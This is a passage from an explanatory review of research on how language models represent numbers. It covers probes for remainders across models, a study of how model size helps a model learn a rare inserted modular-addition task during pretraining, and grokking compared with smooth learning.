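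Model size alone does not explain the differences. GPT-2 XL has 12 times as many parameters as the smallest GPT-2 but does no better for T = 3, 7 or 9. Llama 3.2 1B, which is newer and slightly smaller than GPT-2 XL, does better for T = 3. Mamba 2.8B scores twice as high for T = 3 as the larger Falcon-Mamba 7B. Only DeepSeek-V3 does well for T = 7 and 9. The models also differ in training data, tokenizer and architecture. Larger models tend to have longer embedding vectors, which give a linear probe more directions to use.

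Results were similar for numbers of up to six digits. The researchers probed the vector at a number's last token, halfway through seven of these models. κ was at least 97 for T = 2, 5 and 10, but near chance for T = 7. The last token contains the last digit, which is all the probe needs for T = 2, 5 and 10. So although the researchers regard this as a harder test, because the last token does not determine the whole number, only the result for T = 7 shows whether a model combines information from all the tokens in this way. None of the seven models did, though DeepSeek-V3 was not among them.

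### Model size with the training text held fixed

To isolate the effect of size, researchers have to train models of different sizes on the same text. In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) did this with versions of OLMo, an open language model, ranging from 4 million to 4 billion parameters. They inserted a new arithmetic task into the pretraining text and controlled how often it appeared.

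The task was addition modulo 100, with 100 randomly chosen tokens standing for the values 0 to 99. If "river" stood for 57 and "lamp" for 68, the token for 25 would follow the pair. The models could not use what they had learned about ordinary numbers, because nothing in the tokens indicated their values. Half of the 10,000 possible pairs appeared in training, at rates from about a thousand examples per batch to one example every ten batches.

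Only the larger models learned to answer the other half, and only when the task was frequent enough. Huang and colleagues looked for periodic features by averaging the residual stream over all questions with the same answer and counting the frequencies that stood out. Larger models formed these features faster when the task appeared at the highest rate. Among models with one billion parameters, those that saw the task more often formed them faster.

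The small models failed even though they were large enough to learn the task. The one-layer network of Nanda and colleagues has far fewer parameters than any of them, and it learned modular addition when trained on nothing else. Huang and colleagues attribute the failure to competition with the rest of the text. In a small model, updates from common text undo what the model has learned about a rare task before the next examples arrive. A large model has enough neurons to learn the common patterns well, so those patterns then cause only weak updates, which leave what it has learned about the rare task intact.

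The direct evidence for this interference comes from a second inserted task, in which the model compared the values of two tokens. In a model with 20 million parameters, updates from ordinary text often overlapped with the direction that mattered for the task. With one billion parameters, the overlap was close to zero on average. The study did not repeat this measurement for addition. It presents interference as one of several reasons why size helps, alongside what a model can represent and how efficiently it uses data.

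The same process could explain why remainders modulo 7 and 9 are readable only in DeepSeek-V3. Predicting text rarely requires these remainders, so a small model might keep losing what little it learns about them. Testing this would require probing how models of several sizes, trained on the same text, represent ordinary numbers. If rarity is the obstacle, adding examples that depend on these remainders should also help a small model. Huang and colleagues suggest that this may be cheaper than using a larger model.

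### Gradual learning and grokking

In the 300-million-parameter transformer, wave strength and the accuracy of remainder probes for T = 2, 5 and 10 rose together smoothly from the start of pretraining. Pythia's heuristic neurons also accumulated gradually over the checkpoints that researchers examined. Toy networks that learn modular addition instead show grokking, a late jump in test accuracy.

Whether a network improves smoothly or suddenly seems to depend on how often its training examples repeat, as in the five-digit experiments of Nanda and colleagues. Networks trained from scratch on nine-digit addition, which has far too many sums to memorize, improved smoothly. In single-token addition, where the 500,000 sums were repeated, the one network that generalized did so in a late jump, after 1.5 to 2 billion of its 3 billion training tokens.

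Grokking can also occur during language pretraining. Huang and colleagues observed it on the coded addition task, which had only 5,000 training pairs. They suggest that similar jumps may happen in ordinary pretraining when a model learns a rare task. The smooth curves for number embeddings do not rule out such jumps, because the remainders for T = 2, 5 and 10 are the ones that models learn most easily and text supports most strongly. Tracking T = 3 or T = 7 as a larger model trains would be a better test.
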